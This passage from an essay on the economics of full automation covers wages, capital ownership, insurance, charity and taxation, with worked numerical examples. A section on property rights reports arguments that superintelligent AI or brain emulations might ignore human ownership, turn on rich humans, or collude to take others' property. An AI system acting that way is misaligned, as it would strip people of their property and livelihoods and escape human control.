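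Patel also argues that only people want a human barista. Machines that build factories and do research for each other don't need to buy anything from people, so when people buy machine-made goods, money leaves the human economy and little of it returns. If owners consumed a quarter of output and spent a fifth of that on human services, those services would make up 5 per cent of the economy. If owners cut their consumption to a tenth of output to invest more, the share would fall to 2 per cent.

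Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* accepts that a concert may need human performers by definition, but argues that capable robots would remove the main reason the labour share has been high, which is that production needed workers. Imas mostly agrees about the labour share, claiming only that it won't fall to zero.

Wages could recover even if labour kept only a small share of income. If human services kept a 5 per cent share in Hanson's model, wages would first drop by 80 per cent, because labour's share starts at 25 per cent. They would then rise with output per person and return to their old level after about five and a half years. If the labour share fell from today's 60 per cent to 1 per cent, output per worker would have to grow sixtyfold to restore the average wage, which would take just under 16 years at 30 per cent a year. But wages would stop rising if the share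 halved every time output per worker doubled.

### The comparison with horses

Hanson, like Leontief, compares workers with horses, which carriages made more useful before cars replaced them. Trammell and Korinek find some comfort in the fact that people still spend money on horses, as they do on sailboats. Adjusted for inflation, spending on horses has risen and fallen without approaching zero.

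Spending on horses is a poor guide to wages, though. When farms and transport companies stopped needing horses, breeders produced fewer of them, so the remaining spending was divided among fewer horses. The human population won't shrink to match the demand for human services. If people spent a constant amount on those services while everyone looked for work in them, pay per worker would be very low. People have one advantage over horses, because they can prefer to buy from each other.

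### Comparing the assumptions

These theories disagree less about economics than about what will be scarce after automation.

| Assumption | What happens to wages | What happens to the labour share |
|---|---|---|
| Machine workers multiply faster than other capital (Hanson) | Fall with the price of computers | Falls to zero |
| Automation outpaces investment (Korinek and Suh) | Collapse to what a machine earns, and recover only if people keep enough tasks | Falls to zero unless wages recover |
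| Computing can do all work and nothing else is scarce (Restrepo) | Stop rising, unless technology also improves | Falls to zero |
| People still complement machines slightly and land is plentiful (Trammell and Korinek) | Rise, but more slowly than output | Falls to zero |
| Machines replace people perfectly and land is scarce (Trammell and Korinek) | Fall slowly at today's land share | Falls to zero |
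| Investors move capital from workers' tools to robots (Trammell and Korinek) | Fall unless human work also improves quickly | Falls to zero |
| People keep spending a fixed share of income on human services (Hanson) | Rise with output per person, after a possible initial drop | Stays above zero |

Several of these could apply in turn. Wages might rise while people were still needed for a few tasks, fall when machines took over those tasks, and recover later if human services kept their share of a much larger economy. No machine can do every job yet, so nobody can measure how closely such machines would substitute for people. Researchers could already measure what customers will pay for a human provider, but Imas told Patel that economists lack even basic data on how demand responds to price.

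## Living on capital: shares, patents and real estate

In Hanson's growth model, human income can rise as fast as the economy even if wages fall, as long as people as a group keep a fixed share of all capital, including the machine workers. They could own machines outright, or lend the money to build them and be repaid from the machines' earnings.

Hanson described such a world in *The Age of Em*, a 2016 book about an economy run by "ems", computer simulations of particular human brains. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he says all humans would quickly have to retire, but collectively they would be rich and get richer fast. The ems would crowd into a few dense cities, earn barely enough to cover their running costs, and leave the rest of the Earth to people, at least for a while. In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan on Econlib, Hanson adds that people could at first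 own most of the em economy and so decide how to use its spare resources. Caplan compares these owners to the majority shareholders of General Motors, whom nobody pities for not assembling the cars themselves.

But a group can get rich while many of its members own nothing. Hanson says in the MIT interview that everyone should have assets or insurance before the change, because it might take only five years once it begins.

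### What $100,000 would become

Suppose capital earns 45 per cent a year and the economy grows at the same rate, both compounded continuously. A household has $100,000 and no wages. The table shows how it fares at four rates of spending.

| Share of wealth spent each year | Yearly spending at the start | Wealth after ten years | Yearly spending after ten years | Share of all wealth, compared with the start |
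|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $9.0 million | $0 | 100% |
| 5% | $5,000 | $5.5 million | $273,000 | 61% |
| 20% | $20,000 | $1.2 million | $244,000 | 14% |
| 45% (the whole return) | $45,000 | $100,000 | $45,000 | 1% |

The household that spends 5 per cent of its wealth each year spends much less at first than the one that spends its whole return, but it spends more from the middle of the sixth year. After ten years it is 55 times as rich as at the start, although its share of all wealth has fallen by about 40 per cent. The share would fall just as much at any other growth rate, provided returns matched it. With both at 10 per cent, the household would have only $165,000 after ten years.

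Few people could live on $5,000 in the first year. Someone who left $1,000 invested for ten years would have $90,000 and could then spend $40,500 a year without reducing the capital, but would need other means of support until then. The 45 per cent return also applies to Hanson's steady state, and returns could be much lower in the years when wages first fell.

### When human ownership shrinks

The household that spends 5 per cent loses share only because other owners spend less. If capital earns 45 per cent and the economy also grows at 45 per cent, the average owner must be reinvesting everything. If all owners spent 5 per cent of their wealth, the economy would grow at 40 per cent and nobody's share would change. In Hanson's figures, the interest rate is about 47 per cent and growth is 45 per cent, so a household could spend 2 per cent of its wealth a year and keep its share.

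Human ownership as a whole would therefore shrink only if some owners were not people and consumed less than people do. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) argues that competition would favour such owners, because firms that have no effective owners, or that belong to other firms, could reinvest all their profits and outcompete firms that pay profits to households. Firms would eventually sell mostly to each other and grow for no purpose.

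How quickly ownerless firms would come to hold most capital depends on how much people spend. Suppose all capital earns 45 per cent a year, and ownerless firms start with 1 per cent of it and reinvest everything they earn, while people own the rest. If people spend 5 per cent of their wealth a year, the ownerless firms take 92 years to reach half of all capital. The economy would have to double more than fifty times in that period, but its energy use could exceed the available sunlight after about twelve doublings. Those twelve doublings would take 21 years and leave the ownerless firms with 3 per cent of capital. If people instead spent 20 per cent of their wealth a year, which is less than half their income, the ownerless firms would hold 73 per cent after twelve doublings. People would then own only 27 per cent of capital, but they would be about 1,100 times as rich as when they started.

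The argument's explanation of why firms with human owners would grow more slowly is weaker. A company can reinvest all its profits even if its shareholders need cash, because they can sell a few shares. These sales transfer ownership to the buyers, so thrifty owners compete with less thrifty ones, and a firm gains no advantage from having no owner. Someone would also have to give the ownerless firms their first capital.

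*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. It describes a dual economy in which advanced AI respects human property, and people and AI each build up their own capital. People run their part with their own minds, perhaps helped by simpler AI tools, and it grows slowly. The AI part grows quickly, and its share of the total approaches 100 per cent. People fall behind however little they spend, because their capital earns less. If they could buy shares in the AI economy, they would earn its returns, so they need the right to invest in it as well as the right to keep what they have.

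At present, automation depends partly on workers' savings, which gives workers a chance to own a share of it. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) defines "automation breakaway" as the point where this dependence ends because savings out of the income from machines and AI workers can pay for all further automation. In the paper's model, an investor who looks ahead starts to rely less on workers' savings while they are still useful, because wages will shrink later. This suggests automated firms might stop seeking small investors' money before wages collapse. People could still buy shares from existing owners if the firms were publicly traded.

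### Who owns capital now

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75.

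It would probably rise further, because rich households own most of the shares. The table shows how publicly traded stock was divided among American households in 2023, according to Trammell and Patel.

| Households, ranked by wealth | Share of publicly traded stock | Average holding, compared with the national average |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | 54 times |
| Next 9% | 39% | 4.3 times |
| Next 40% | 6% | 0.15 times |
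| Poorest 50% | 1% | 0.02 times |

The average household in the top 1 per cent thus owns 2,700 times as much stock as the average household in the poorer half. In 2022, 42 per cent of Americans owned no stock at all. ImpactAlpha's *Designing broad-based ownership of AI to share power along with wealth* gives similar, more recent figures, with the richest tenth owning about 90 per cent of shares and mutual funds and the poorer half about 1 per cent.

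Wealth is even more concentrated worldwide. The World Inequality Report 2022 estimated that the richest tenth of adults owned 76 per cent of the world's wealth in 2021 and the poorest half owned 2 per cent.

Trammell guesses that even if wages stay high after full automation, most people will eventually live on redistribution or on investments, including ones that started small. If wages fell too low to live on, the quarter of Americans with no net wealth would depend on redistribution or gifts, unless they had saved something first.

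### Shares

Hanson recommends a portfolio of assets likely to keep their value, such as stocks, real estate and intellectual property, according to Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years*. These assets would fare very differently after full automation.

Shares are the most direct claim on machines. Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, says a dollar put in the American stock market in 1989 has grown to more than 15 times the value of a dollar tied to median wages, according to ImpactAlpha. Trammell and Patel expect index funds, which own a slice of every large public company, to pay higher dividends after full automation.

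The price of the fund might still fall. A share is worth roughly its yearly dividend divided by the gap between the return investors want and the growth rate of dividends. If a share pays $5, the dividend grows by 2 per cent a year and investors want 7 per cent, it is worth $5 / 0.05, or $100. Suppose automation raises dividend growth to 40 per cent, but investors can now get 47 per cent elsewhere. The share is then worth $5 / 0.07, or $71. Someone who can hold on to it does well, since the dividend passes $140 within ten years, but someone who has to sell in the first year to pay the rent gets less than the share was worth before.

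It's also hard to know which companies to own. Trammell and Patel note that the developers of a new technology have usually kept little of the profit it creates. Most of the gains from railways, for instance, went to people who bought and sold the goods that trains could now carry, rather than to the railways' engineers or owners. An AI company might likewise earn less than the owners of mines, power stations or factories that AI makes more useful. An index fund avoids the need to guess but includes only public companies.

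The fastest-growing companies are often private, so only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. Private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent today. Trammell and Patel attribute this mainly to the growing importance of technology and other assets that outsiders can't easily value. Small investors can't pay experts to study an unfamiliar technology, as large investors can, so they offer less for the shares. A company could publish the details to reassure them, but this might help its competitors. If wealth became very concentrated, companies would have even less reason to go public, since small investors would have little money to offer.

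Ordinary shareholders have some access to private companies, because public companies own parts of them, as Microsoft does of OpenAI. AI might also make private companies easier to value, or make it cheaper to pool small savings. But even a modest gap in returns would compound. If large investors earned 45 per cent a year and small ones 40 per cent, a small investor who spent nothing would lose 40 per cent of their relative wealth in ten years, as much as the household that spent 5 per cent.

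### Patents

In most countries, a patent gives its owner the sole right to an invention for 20 years from the application. The world economy currently takes longer than that to double. At 45 per cent growth, it would double thirteen times in those 20 years, becoming about 8,000 times larger. The patent's expiry would therefore matter much less than the invention being replaced by a better one.

Suppose a patent earns $10,000 a year in royalties, which grow with the economy at 45 per cent a year, and investors also want a return of 45 per cent. The growth in royalties offsets the discount for waiting, so a patent with 20 years left is worth $200,000. If the patent faces a constant risk of being replaced by a newer invention, with an average wait of ten years, it is worth about $86,000. If the average wait is one year, it is worth only $10,000. Fast research by machines would make short waits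 more likely, and machines could also look for legal ways around a patent.

The owner of such a patent must keep investing part of the royalties in something that lasts, because they stop when the patent loses its value. A company that does its own research can replace its old inventions with new ones, which an individual with a single patent usually can't. Most people would therefore benefit from patents only by owning shares in companies that keep inventing.

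### Land and houses

Hanson predicts in IEEE Spectrum that real estate owners would get richer about as fast as the economy grows. Trammell and Patel are much less hopeful about ordinary houses, which make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans.

They point out that the median American house costs about $411,000, which would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so the ground itself makes up little of the price of most houses. The rest pays for the building, which wears out, and for being near other people, which matters less when nobody has to commute. Robots could also build better houses cheaply, and nobody will pay much more for an old house than a new one next door costs to build.

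Land could become more valuable, because machines need space and sunlight and people can't make much more land. If natural resources kept their present share of income, about 5 per cent, total rents would grow as fast as the economy. Trammell and Patel expect the share to approach 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world, though they think it may stay low for a long time. So landowners might do no better than shareholders at first but much better later.

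The value of land would depend on its location. Suppose a $400,000 house stands on land worth $80,000. If the site is useful for machines and its value keeps pace with an economy growing at 45 per cent, the land is worth $7.2 million after ten years. If it is only useful for housing in a shrinking suburb, it may be worth less than $80,000. Trammell and Patel's prediction fits the suburbs of Kansas City, while Hanson's fits property in or near the em cities, where billions of tiny robots could live in the space of one skyscraper and pay rents that most humans couldn't afford.

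A house is still worth having in such an economy, even if it is a poor investment. Its owner doesn't pay rent, so they can live on much less income than a tenant. If automated industry's demand for land does raise its price, the owner can sell and move, whereas a tenant has to move without being paid for it.

### Whether inequality would last

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past because, as long as machines needed workers, the savings of the rich lowered returns and raised wages. Full automation would end this effect, and a family that saved more than others could grow richer relative to them indefinitely.

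If everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. With unequal saving or returns, the coefficient would keep rising towards 1. If two families started with equal wealth and one family's wealth grew two percentage points a year faster, that family would be about seven times as rich as the other after a century.

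People's willingness to take risks would also affect how much they end up owning, and those who take too much risk would typically fall behind. Consider an investment that each year either triples or loses 90 per cent of its value, with equal chances. On average it gains 55 per cent a year. But a gain and a loss together turn $100 into $30, so someone who always invests everything in it will typically lose 45 per cent a year. Someone who keeps half their money in cash, rebalancing every year, will typically gain 5 per cent. The best proportion to invest, given by the Kelly rule, is about 31 per cent, which typically gains 8 per cent a year. Trammell and Patel point out that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, people who roughly follow this rule will almost certainly end up owning nearly everything.

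Inheritance would matter far more than it does now. Today young people can build up savings from their wages, and rich families often lose their position when an heir spends the money. Without good wages, the children of an heir who spent everything could never catch up. Trammell and Patel expect more families to set up trusts that stop heirs from spending quickly. Charitable foundations could also grow enormously. American law makes them spend about 5 per cent of their assets a year, which would hardly slow their growth if they earned 45 per cent a year.

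The gap between countries could become permanent for the same reason. Poor countries have often grown faster than rich ones by giving their workers better equipment. If workers no longer limit output, a country's income will depend mainly on how much capital it starts with. Natural resources wouldn't close the gap, since they account for so little of the world's income and foreigners own much of what poor countries have, including about half in South Africa.

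Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that Trammell and Patel jump to an extreme case. For capital to take all income, either machines must replace workers perfectly, or capital must keep earning more than savers demand, however much of it there is. Albrecht thinks capital's share might instead rise to 50, 60 or 70 per cent and stop. This would make a big difference to people with no savings. If labour kept 30 per cent of income in an economy ten times as large as today's, total wages would be five times as high as now.

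Albrecht adds that rapid progress makes machines obsolete sooner, so investors need higher returns to compensate. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30 per cent of their value a year, which means an investor who wants 5 per cent must earn about 35 per cent before this loss. Capital can still grow if machines produce enough, as they do in Hanson's model, where computers lose value about as fast. Scarce land or energy is a more convincing reason for returns to fall, and would shift income to its owners, not necessarily to workers.

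Others agree that there would be inequality but doubt that it would be so bad. Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, asks why it should matter who owns the robots if robots can meet everyone's material needs. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, would gladly accept a thousand times more wealth and a long life in a world where other people owned galaxies. But he also points out that cheap goods don't help someone with no income at all, and that great wealth can buy political power. Political power seems the more serious problem, because the poor would depend on political decisions for their income.

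### Whether property rights would hold

All these calculations assume that people can keep what they own. Mowshowitz considers this the weakest part of Trammell and Patel's argument. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on this assumption to showing the sea an index card that says you own it. A superintelligent AI that didn't care about human law would have no reason to respect a share certificate.

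Hanson expects property to survive mainly because robots would be part of the same economy as people. Hanson argues in IEEE Spectrum that wars mostly happen between separate nations and ethnic groups, not between tall and short people, who trade, make friends and marry each other. Robots that traded with people every day would similarly have little reason to attack them. But retired owners wouldn't work alongside ems, and most would live outside the em cities, which would separate the two groups in the way Hanson thinks makes conflict more likely.

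Caplan makes a similar objection in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, published on Bet On It. If ems think like people, they might well turn on a small, rich population that contributes nothing to the economy. They would also have more time to do so, because Hanson expects them typically to run a thousand times faster than a human brain, which would fit a thousand em generations into thirty calendar years. If each generation had a 0.1 per cent chance of starting such a conflict, the chance of one in thirty years would be 63 per cent. However, Hanson thinks the em era might last only a year or two. Over two years, the chance would be about 6 per cent, though people would then have to keep their property through whatever came next.

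People could also lose their wealth legally. Overcoming Bias' *Em Redistribution* notes that if ems and humans shared a system of redistribution, money would flow from humans to ems, since even the poorest humans would be richer than a typical em. Wars could speed up redistribution. The top American tax rate rose from 15 to 67 per cent in 1917, when the country entered the First World War.

Another difficulty is whether AI systems could own property. According to Mowshowitz, AIs would find it hard to do business without property rights, but with them they would end up with nearly all the capital because they would invest better than people. Mowshowitz mentions Guive Assadi's proposal to give AIs property rights so that they have a stake in the legal system. That might make them more willing to defend property in general, but they could also agree to respect each other's property and take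 everyone else's, as has often happened to rich groups that lost their power.

Trammell and Patel reply that people might keep some power even when nobody needs their work, because the ability to cause great damage can also force others to listen. This is an unreliable way to secure an income, since machines that can do every job can also do the work of soldiers and police. Mowshowitz cites the AI researcher Jan Kulveit's objection that people's share of the capacity for violence would shrink along with their share of capital.

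A better reason for hope is that supporting people would soon cost very little. At 45 per cent growth, today's entire world output would be only about 1 per cent of output after ten years. Even owners who cared only slightly about human welfare might pay that. But Hanson's claim requires people to keep a fixed share of all capital. If people owned half of everything, taking it from them would be worth half the economy, however large it grew. Property rights that guarantee a comfortable life therefore seem much more likely to last than rights that let human income grow as fast as the economy.

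## People without capital: insurance, charity and taxation

A cleaner who rents a flat and has no savings would gain nothing directly from capital that doubled in value every eighteen months. If wages fell below the cost of living, people in this position would need insurance payouts, gifts or money from the state.

| Source of support | Who pays | When people must arrange it | How it could fail |
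|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Investors who doubt that most jobs will disappear | Before investors expect it to happen | Too few people buy enough cover |
| Charity | Donors | No arrangement needed | Donors give too little, or give to other causes |
| Taxes and public ownership | Owners of capital, or everyone who buys things | Taxes at any time, public funds before shares become too expensive | The government can't collect the money or stops paying it out |

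### Insuring against the loss of most jobs

A fire insurer can pay for one burnt house because thousands of other customers' houses are still standing. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists the conditions that make a risk insurable, including many independent cases and a calculable chance of loss. Full automation would hit almost every worker within a few years, so the losses would not be independent. It has also never happened before, so insurers have no record from which to calculate the chance of loss.

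State unemployment insurance has the same weakness. Suppose benefits replace half of a lost wage and the people still in work pay for them. With 5 per cent of workers unemployed, those still working pay 2.6 per cent of their wages. With half unemployed they pay 50 per cent, and with two thirds unemployed they pay all of their wages. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (2025) therefore proposes a separate fund, to which companies that use a lot of AI would contribute more. Recipients who later earned over $400,000 a year would pay some of it back. After full automation hardly anyone would earn that much from work, so companies would have to provide nearly all the money, and the insurance would in effect be a tax on automation. In *Resilient by Design* (2025), the economist Ioana Marinescu recommends insurance for short spells of unemployment and treats a lasting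 shortage of jobs as a separate problem.

The economist Robert Shiller proposed "livelihood insurance", which would pay people according to how their whole occupation was doing. *Toward Livelihood Insurance* argues that it would have helped restaurant workers in the coronavirus pandemic much more precisely than the payments the American government sent to all taxpayers. Such insurance works if some occupations do well while others do badly, but if machines replaced workers in every occupation, only owners of capital could fund the payouts.

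An insurer would also need to hold its reserves in assets that keep or gain value when machines take over people's work. Office buildings, for example, would lose their tenants just as the claims arrived.

Hanson's plan in *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance* gets around this by paying out the reserve itself. A financial firm takes shares in a global fund of stocks, bonds and property and splits each one into two claims. Workers buy the claim that becomes the whole share if machines take most jobs by a certain date. Investors buy the other claim, which becomes the whole share if machines don't. Exactly one of the two claims will pay, so nobody has to trust an insurer to find the money. As the date approaches, workers switch to claims with later dates.

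In this example, a share costs $100 today and investors want an average return of 4 per cent a year. They see a 10 per cent chance that machines will take most jobs within ten years, in which case the share will be worth $400. Otherwise it will be worth $120. The average is $148, which is what $100 grows to in ten years at 4 per cent. The workers' claim is worth $27 today and the investors' claim $73. If machines do not take most jobs in that time, the worker loses $27 and the investor turns $73 into $120, a return of 5.1 per cent a year. Someone who had bought the whole share would have earned only 1.8 per cent a year.

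How many claims a worker needs depends on what capital earns after automation. The table shows the cost of replacing a $30,000 annual wage indefinitely, assuming the share is worth $400 in every case.

| Return on capital after automation | Capital needed | Claims needed | Cost today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $600,000 | 1,500 | $40,500 |
| 10% | $300,000 | 750 | $20,250 |
| 45% | $67,000 | 167 | $4,500 |

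Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000-a-year job against automation would cost about $300 a year if the yearly risk of losing it is 1 per cent. At fair odds, $300 buys a payout of $30,000, which replaces one year's wages. Most workers could afford permanent cover only if automation raised investment returns enormously. It does in Hanson's growth model, but a worker who relied on that model would be badly underinsured if it were wrong.

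Hanson suggests defining the event as a fall in labour force participation from above 35 per cent to below 10 per cent in under ten years. But participation includes people who are looking for work, so it could stay high even if nobody found any. People might also keep their jobs while their pay fell to a few cents an hour, as it does in Hanson's growth model. A contract tied to total wages would cover both cases, although total wages would be harder to measure.

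Hanson also hopes that everyone could learn from the prices how likely mass job loss was. The prices would give some warning but would overstate the probability. In the example, the workers' claim costs 27 per cent of the share's price, although the chance that the machines arrive is only 10 per cent, because the share is worth so much more if they do.

### Why hardly anyone sells or buys it

Hanson has promoted this idea for years without persuading anyone to set it up, and blames regulations that may prevent firms from selling such claims to workers. Low demand is probably just as important. People with no savings have more urgent uses for $4,500, and people who expect machines to make everything cheap see little need for insurance. The designer of a new financial contract also has to pay to explain it to the public, while competitors can copy it within months. In 1985 a New York exchange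 opened a market for protection against inflation, but inflation had already fallen, and trading had almost stopped by the following year.

To address low demand, Hanson suggests that technology companies buy the claims for their employees and cities buy them for their residents. A city that planned to tax its residents instead might find that they had all lost their incomes at the same time.

People with some savings can already buy shares in AI companies as a rough substitute. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), a paper that AI agents wrote from the economist Andrew Chen's outline, models investors who fear a sudden leap in AI. In the main example, the leap raises total output by half but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes a quarter less. If the yearly chance of a leap is 1 per cent, investors pay 26.5 times yearly dividends for AI shares and 13.3 times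 for other shares. The protection is incomplete because publicly traded shares don't cover private companies or those that don't exist yet.

The lack of insurance might also affect politics. In Chen's model, cautious people who can't insure themselves may prefer to stop AI development even when they are more likely to gain from it than to lose. (Chen notes that the proof works only if the model leaves out the risk of human extinction.)

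Mowshowitz objects that even people insured under Hanson's plan would suffer if mass unemployment damaged society. Hanson replies that the damage would be smaller if more people had insurance. That seems right, but the plan's success then depends on many people buying insurance, and those who need it most are the least able to afford it.

### What charity could pay for

Charity does not have to be arranged in advance, and fast growth would make it very cheap. If world output doubled every eighteen months for ten years, 1 per cent of it would then equal all of today's output, or about $22,000 a year for every person alive, at 2021 prices. Giving everyone $3 a day, the World Bank's extreme poverty line, would cost 0.05 per cent of output.

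Americans already give about 2 per cent of GDP to charity, or $617 billion in 2025, according to Giving USA's *Charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025*. But most of this money doesn't go to people who lack an income. Religious organisations received $152 billion and education $92 billion, compared with $100 billion for human services, the category that includes food banks and shelters.

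Replacing lost wages would be much harder in the early years than in the tenth. Suppose wages, now about 60 per cent of output, disappeared at the start. Replacing them at today's level would take 30 per cent of output after the first doubling and 15 per cent after the second. The share would fall below 2 per cent after seven and a half years, or after about seventeen if the economy doubled every three and a half years instead. Donors have never given anything like 30 per cent of output, so charity could support everyone only after most of the growth had happened.

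Donors also tend to give close to home. In 2025, $33 billion of American giving went to international affairs, which was 5 per cent of the total and about 0.1 per cent of GDP. If the American economy grew a hundredfold and its people gave the same share, people in other countries would receive an average of about $420 a year each, which would keep few of them alive at today's prices. If Americans gave 1 per cent of GDP, the average would be about $3,900, which is more than many of those people earn now. Americans would then be giving foreigners about ten times the share of income they give today, but they would keep the other 99 per cent of a much larger income.

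Very rich donors might well give away 1 per cent, since it would hardly affect how they lived. But if they don't, we can't rely on government aid to replace their giving. Ainsworth (2025), in *Could US charitable giving eclipse the government as a source of aid?*, reported that private American giving abroad might soon exceed the government's, even though private giving was growing more slowly than before.

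### How much redistribution would be needed

The economist Alex Tabarrok argues in *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) that less redistribution may be needed than people fear, even if labour's share of income falls a long way. He starts from an economy that would grow by 2 per cent a year per person without AI and pay workers 60 per cent of its output. If AI raises growth to 5 per cent, output after ten years is 34 per cent higher than it would have been. Labour's share can then fall to 45 per cent and workers still earn about as much in total as they would have without AI, because 45 per cent of 1.34 is about 60 per cent of 1.

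Tabarrok also does the calculation for 10 per cent growth. The last two rows of the table use the same formula for faster growth.

| Growth for ten years | Output compared with 2% growth | Labour share that leaves total labour income unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3 times | 45% |
| 10% | 2.1 times | 28% |
| 30% | 11 times | 5% |
| 57% (a doubling every eighteen months) | 74 times | 0.8% |

In Tabarrok's most dramatic scenario, growth is 10 per cent and the labour share falls to 22.9 per cent. A transfer of 5.3 per cent of GDP would make up the difference.

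These results don't cover full automation, because workers in all of Tabarrok's scenarios still earn at least a fifth of a growing economy. If wages disappeared, transfers would have to supply the entire percentage in the last column. At 10 per cent growth, that is 28 per cent of GDP instead of 5.3 per cent. At 57 per cent growth, it is less than 1 per cent, so the transfers needed under full automation would be small only if growth were also extremely fast. These figures are for the tenth year, and people without savings would have needed support for years by then.

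Part of Tabarrok's remedy would stop working too. Tabarrok's follow-up, *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026), proposes moving taxes from wages to consumption. If workers earn and spend 45 per cent of income, each dollar of tax moved saves them 55 cents. This would help an accountant whose pay had fallen, but someone with no wage would gain nothing from a cut in wage tax. Tabarrok acknowledges that total labour income can stay the same while many people lose everything.

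Wasted tax revenue would matter less than it does today. In one of Chen's examples, AI makes output ten times as large, but the typical household's share falls so far that the household consumes half as much as it did before AI. A 30 per cent tax on the AI owners' consumption, with 27 per cent of the revenue wasted, would let the household consume 3.5 times as much as it did before AI. The household would still consume more than it did before AI unless about 88 per cent of the revenue was wasted.

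### What governments could tax

Most rich countries now rely heavily on taxing wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that such taxes could raise as a share of output:

s / (1 + εs)

where s is the labour share and ε is the percentage by which people work more when their take-home pay rises by 1 per cent. If ε is 0.5, the limit is 46 per cent of output at today's labour share of 60 per cent, but less than 5 per cent if the labour share falls to 5. Total American taxes are about 25 per cent of GDP.

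Korinek and Lockwood would mainly tax consumption as long as people still consume most of what the economy doesn't invest. A 25 per cent tax on everything people buy reduces the purchasing power of their wealth by a fifth whether they spend it now or later, so it doesn't discourage saving. A tax on income from capital does, because it lowers the return on saving. If capital earns 45 per cent a year, a 20 per cent tax on that income cuts the return to 36 per cent. With continuous compounding, $100,000 would then grow to $3.7 million over ten years instead of $9.0 million.

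In Korinek and Lockwood's simplest model without labour, a high enough consumption tax would make everyone's consumption almost equal without slowing growth. In practice, people would evade a very high tax or make more things at home. If that limited the consumption tax rate, Korinek and Lockwood would also accept some tax on capital income, even though it would slow growth.

Another difficulty is that fast growth leaves little consumption to tax. In Hanson's model, people invest about three quarters of output. If the remaining quarter includes the tax, a 25 per cent consumption tax raises 5 per cent of output. That revenue would be enough to replace all of today's wages once output had grown twelvefold, which would take a little over five years. Until then, the government would need a higher rate, other taxes or borrowing to replace them.

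Korinek and Lockwood would tax rents heavily at every stage. Rents are earnings beyond what is needed to get something supplied, such as the income from unimproved land, radio frequencies or a monopoly. Taxing them doesn't reduce supply. Land, for example, is there whether or not it is taxed. If land and energy came to earn most of the income after automation, such taxes could raise much more than they do now. But the earnings from a new mineral deposit can look like rent even though a company spent years searching for it, and taxing all of them would discourage further searches.

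Several proposals would tax AI directly. *Position* (2026) calls for more research on taxing tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process and produce. Korinek and Lockwood would apply a token tax only to households, where it acts like a sales tax. Taxing businesses' tokens too would discourage them from using AI even where it made them more productive. Korinek and Lockwood also oppose taxing the ownership of robots and computers at this stage, because that would discourage investment.

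*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* favours capital taxes much more strongly. In its model, income from AI software eventually shrinks to nothing as a share of output, because software is easy to copy while robots and computers remain scarce. A token tax would then raise very little, and only taxing physical capital or sharing its ownership could keep inequality down. The disagreement with Korinek and Lockwood is mainly about how well consumption taxes would work. A consumption tax would reach owners while slowing growth less than a capital tax would, provided they spent a substantial part of their wealth and couldn't hide it. But it would leave their wealth untouched for as long as they reinvested almost everything.

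Korinek and Lockwood analyse the extreme case, in which AI systems own all the capital and people receive only what the state takes from it in tax. Taking more now leaves less capital to grow and be taxed later. In their basic model, the best tax takes about 4 per cent of the capital each year, which is the rate at which people are assumed to discount the future. The best rate is higher if people are less willing to wait for a larger income. In one version with this assumption, it is 11 per cent if untaxed capital would grow by 20 per cent a year, and about 22 per cent if it would grow by 57 per cent. These results are a useful guide to how much to take, but a government might not be able to tax machines that already controlled the whole economy.

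### Public funds, basic income and shares of computing

Governments could also own part of the capital and share out the income. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* distinguishes universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, from universal basic capital, which gives everyone a right to part of the income from capital. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions a proposal by Bearer-Friend and Polcz to build up public ownership by having AI companies pay a tax in shares.

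A public fund would start small and grow very fast. American output is about $90,000 per person and capital is worth 2.9 years of output, so a fund with a tenth of all capital would own about $26,000 for each resident. If it paid out 5 per cent of its value each year, each resident would receive $1,300 in the first year. If capital earned 45 per cent a year, the payment would reach about $71,000 after ten years. Taxes would therefore have to supplement the payments at first, when people who had just lost their wages would need the money most.

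The government can build up the fund without knowing when automation will come. The fund earns ordinary returns if AI disappoints, and it gains if AI takes over most work and revenue from wage taxes falls. Korinek and Lockwood value this kind of insurance and recommend building up such funds early. But buying a tenth of American capital would cost about $9 trillion at today's prices, so the government would have to acquire it gradually or take shares as a tax.

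A basic income fixed in dollars would soon become insignificant relative to the economy. Paying every American $1,000 a month would cost about 13 per cent of output today, but less than 0.2 per cent after ten years of growth at 45 per cent. Linking the payment to income from capital would prevent this, but would give capital owners a strong reason to lobby for a weaker link. Basic capital keeps pace with the economy without such a link, as long as the fund reinvests enough.

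*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* argues that people should not be able to sell their basic capital, because if they could, ownership would become concentrated again. The rule is sensible in the long run, but it would be hard on people at the start, when someone with $26,000 in the fund and no money for rent would receive only $1,300.

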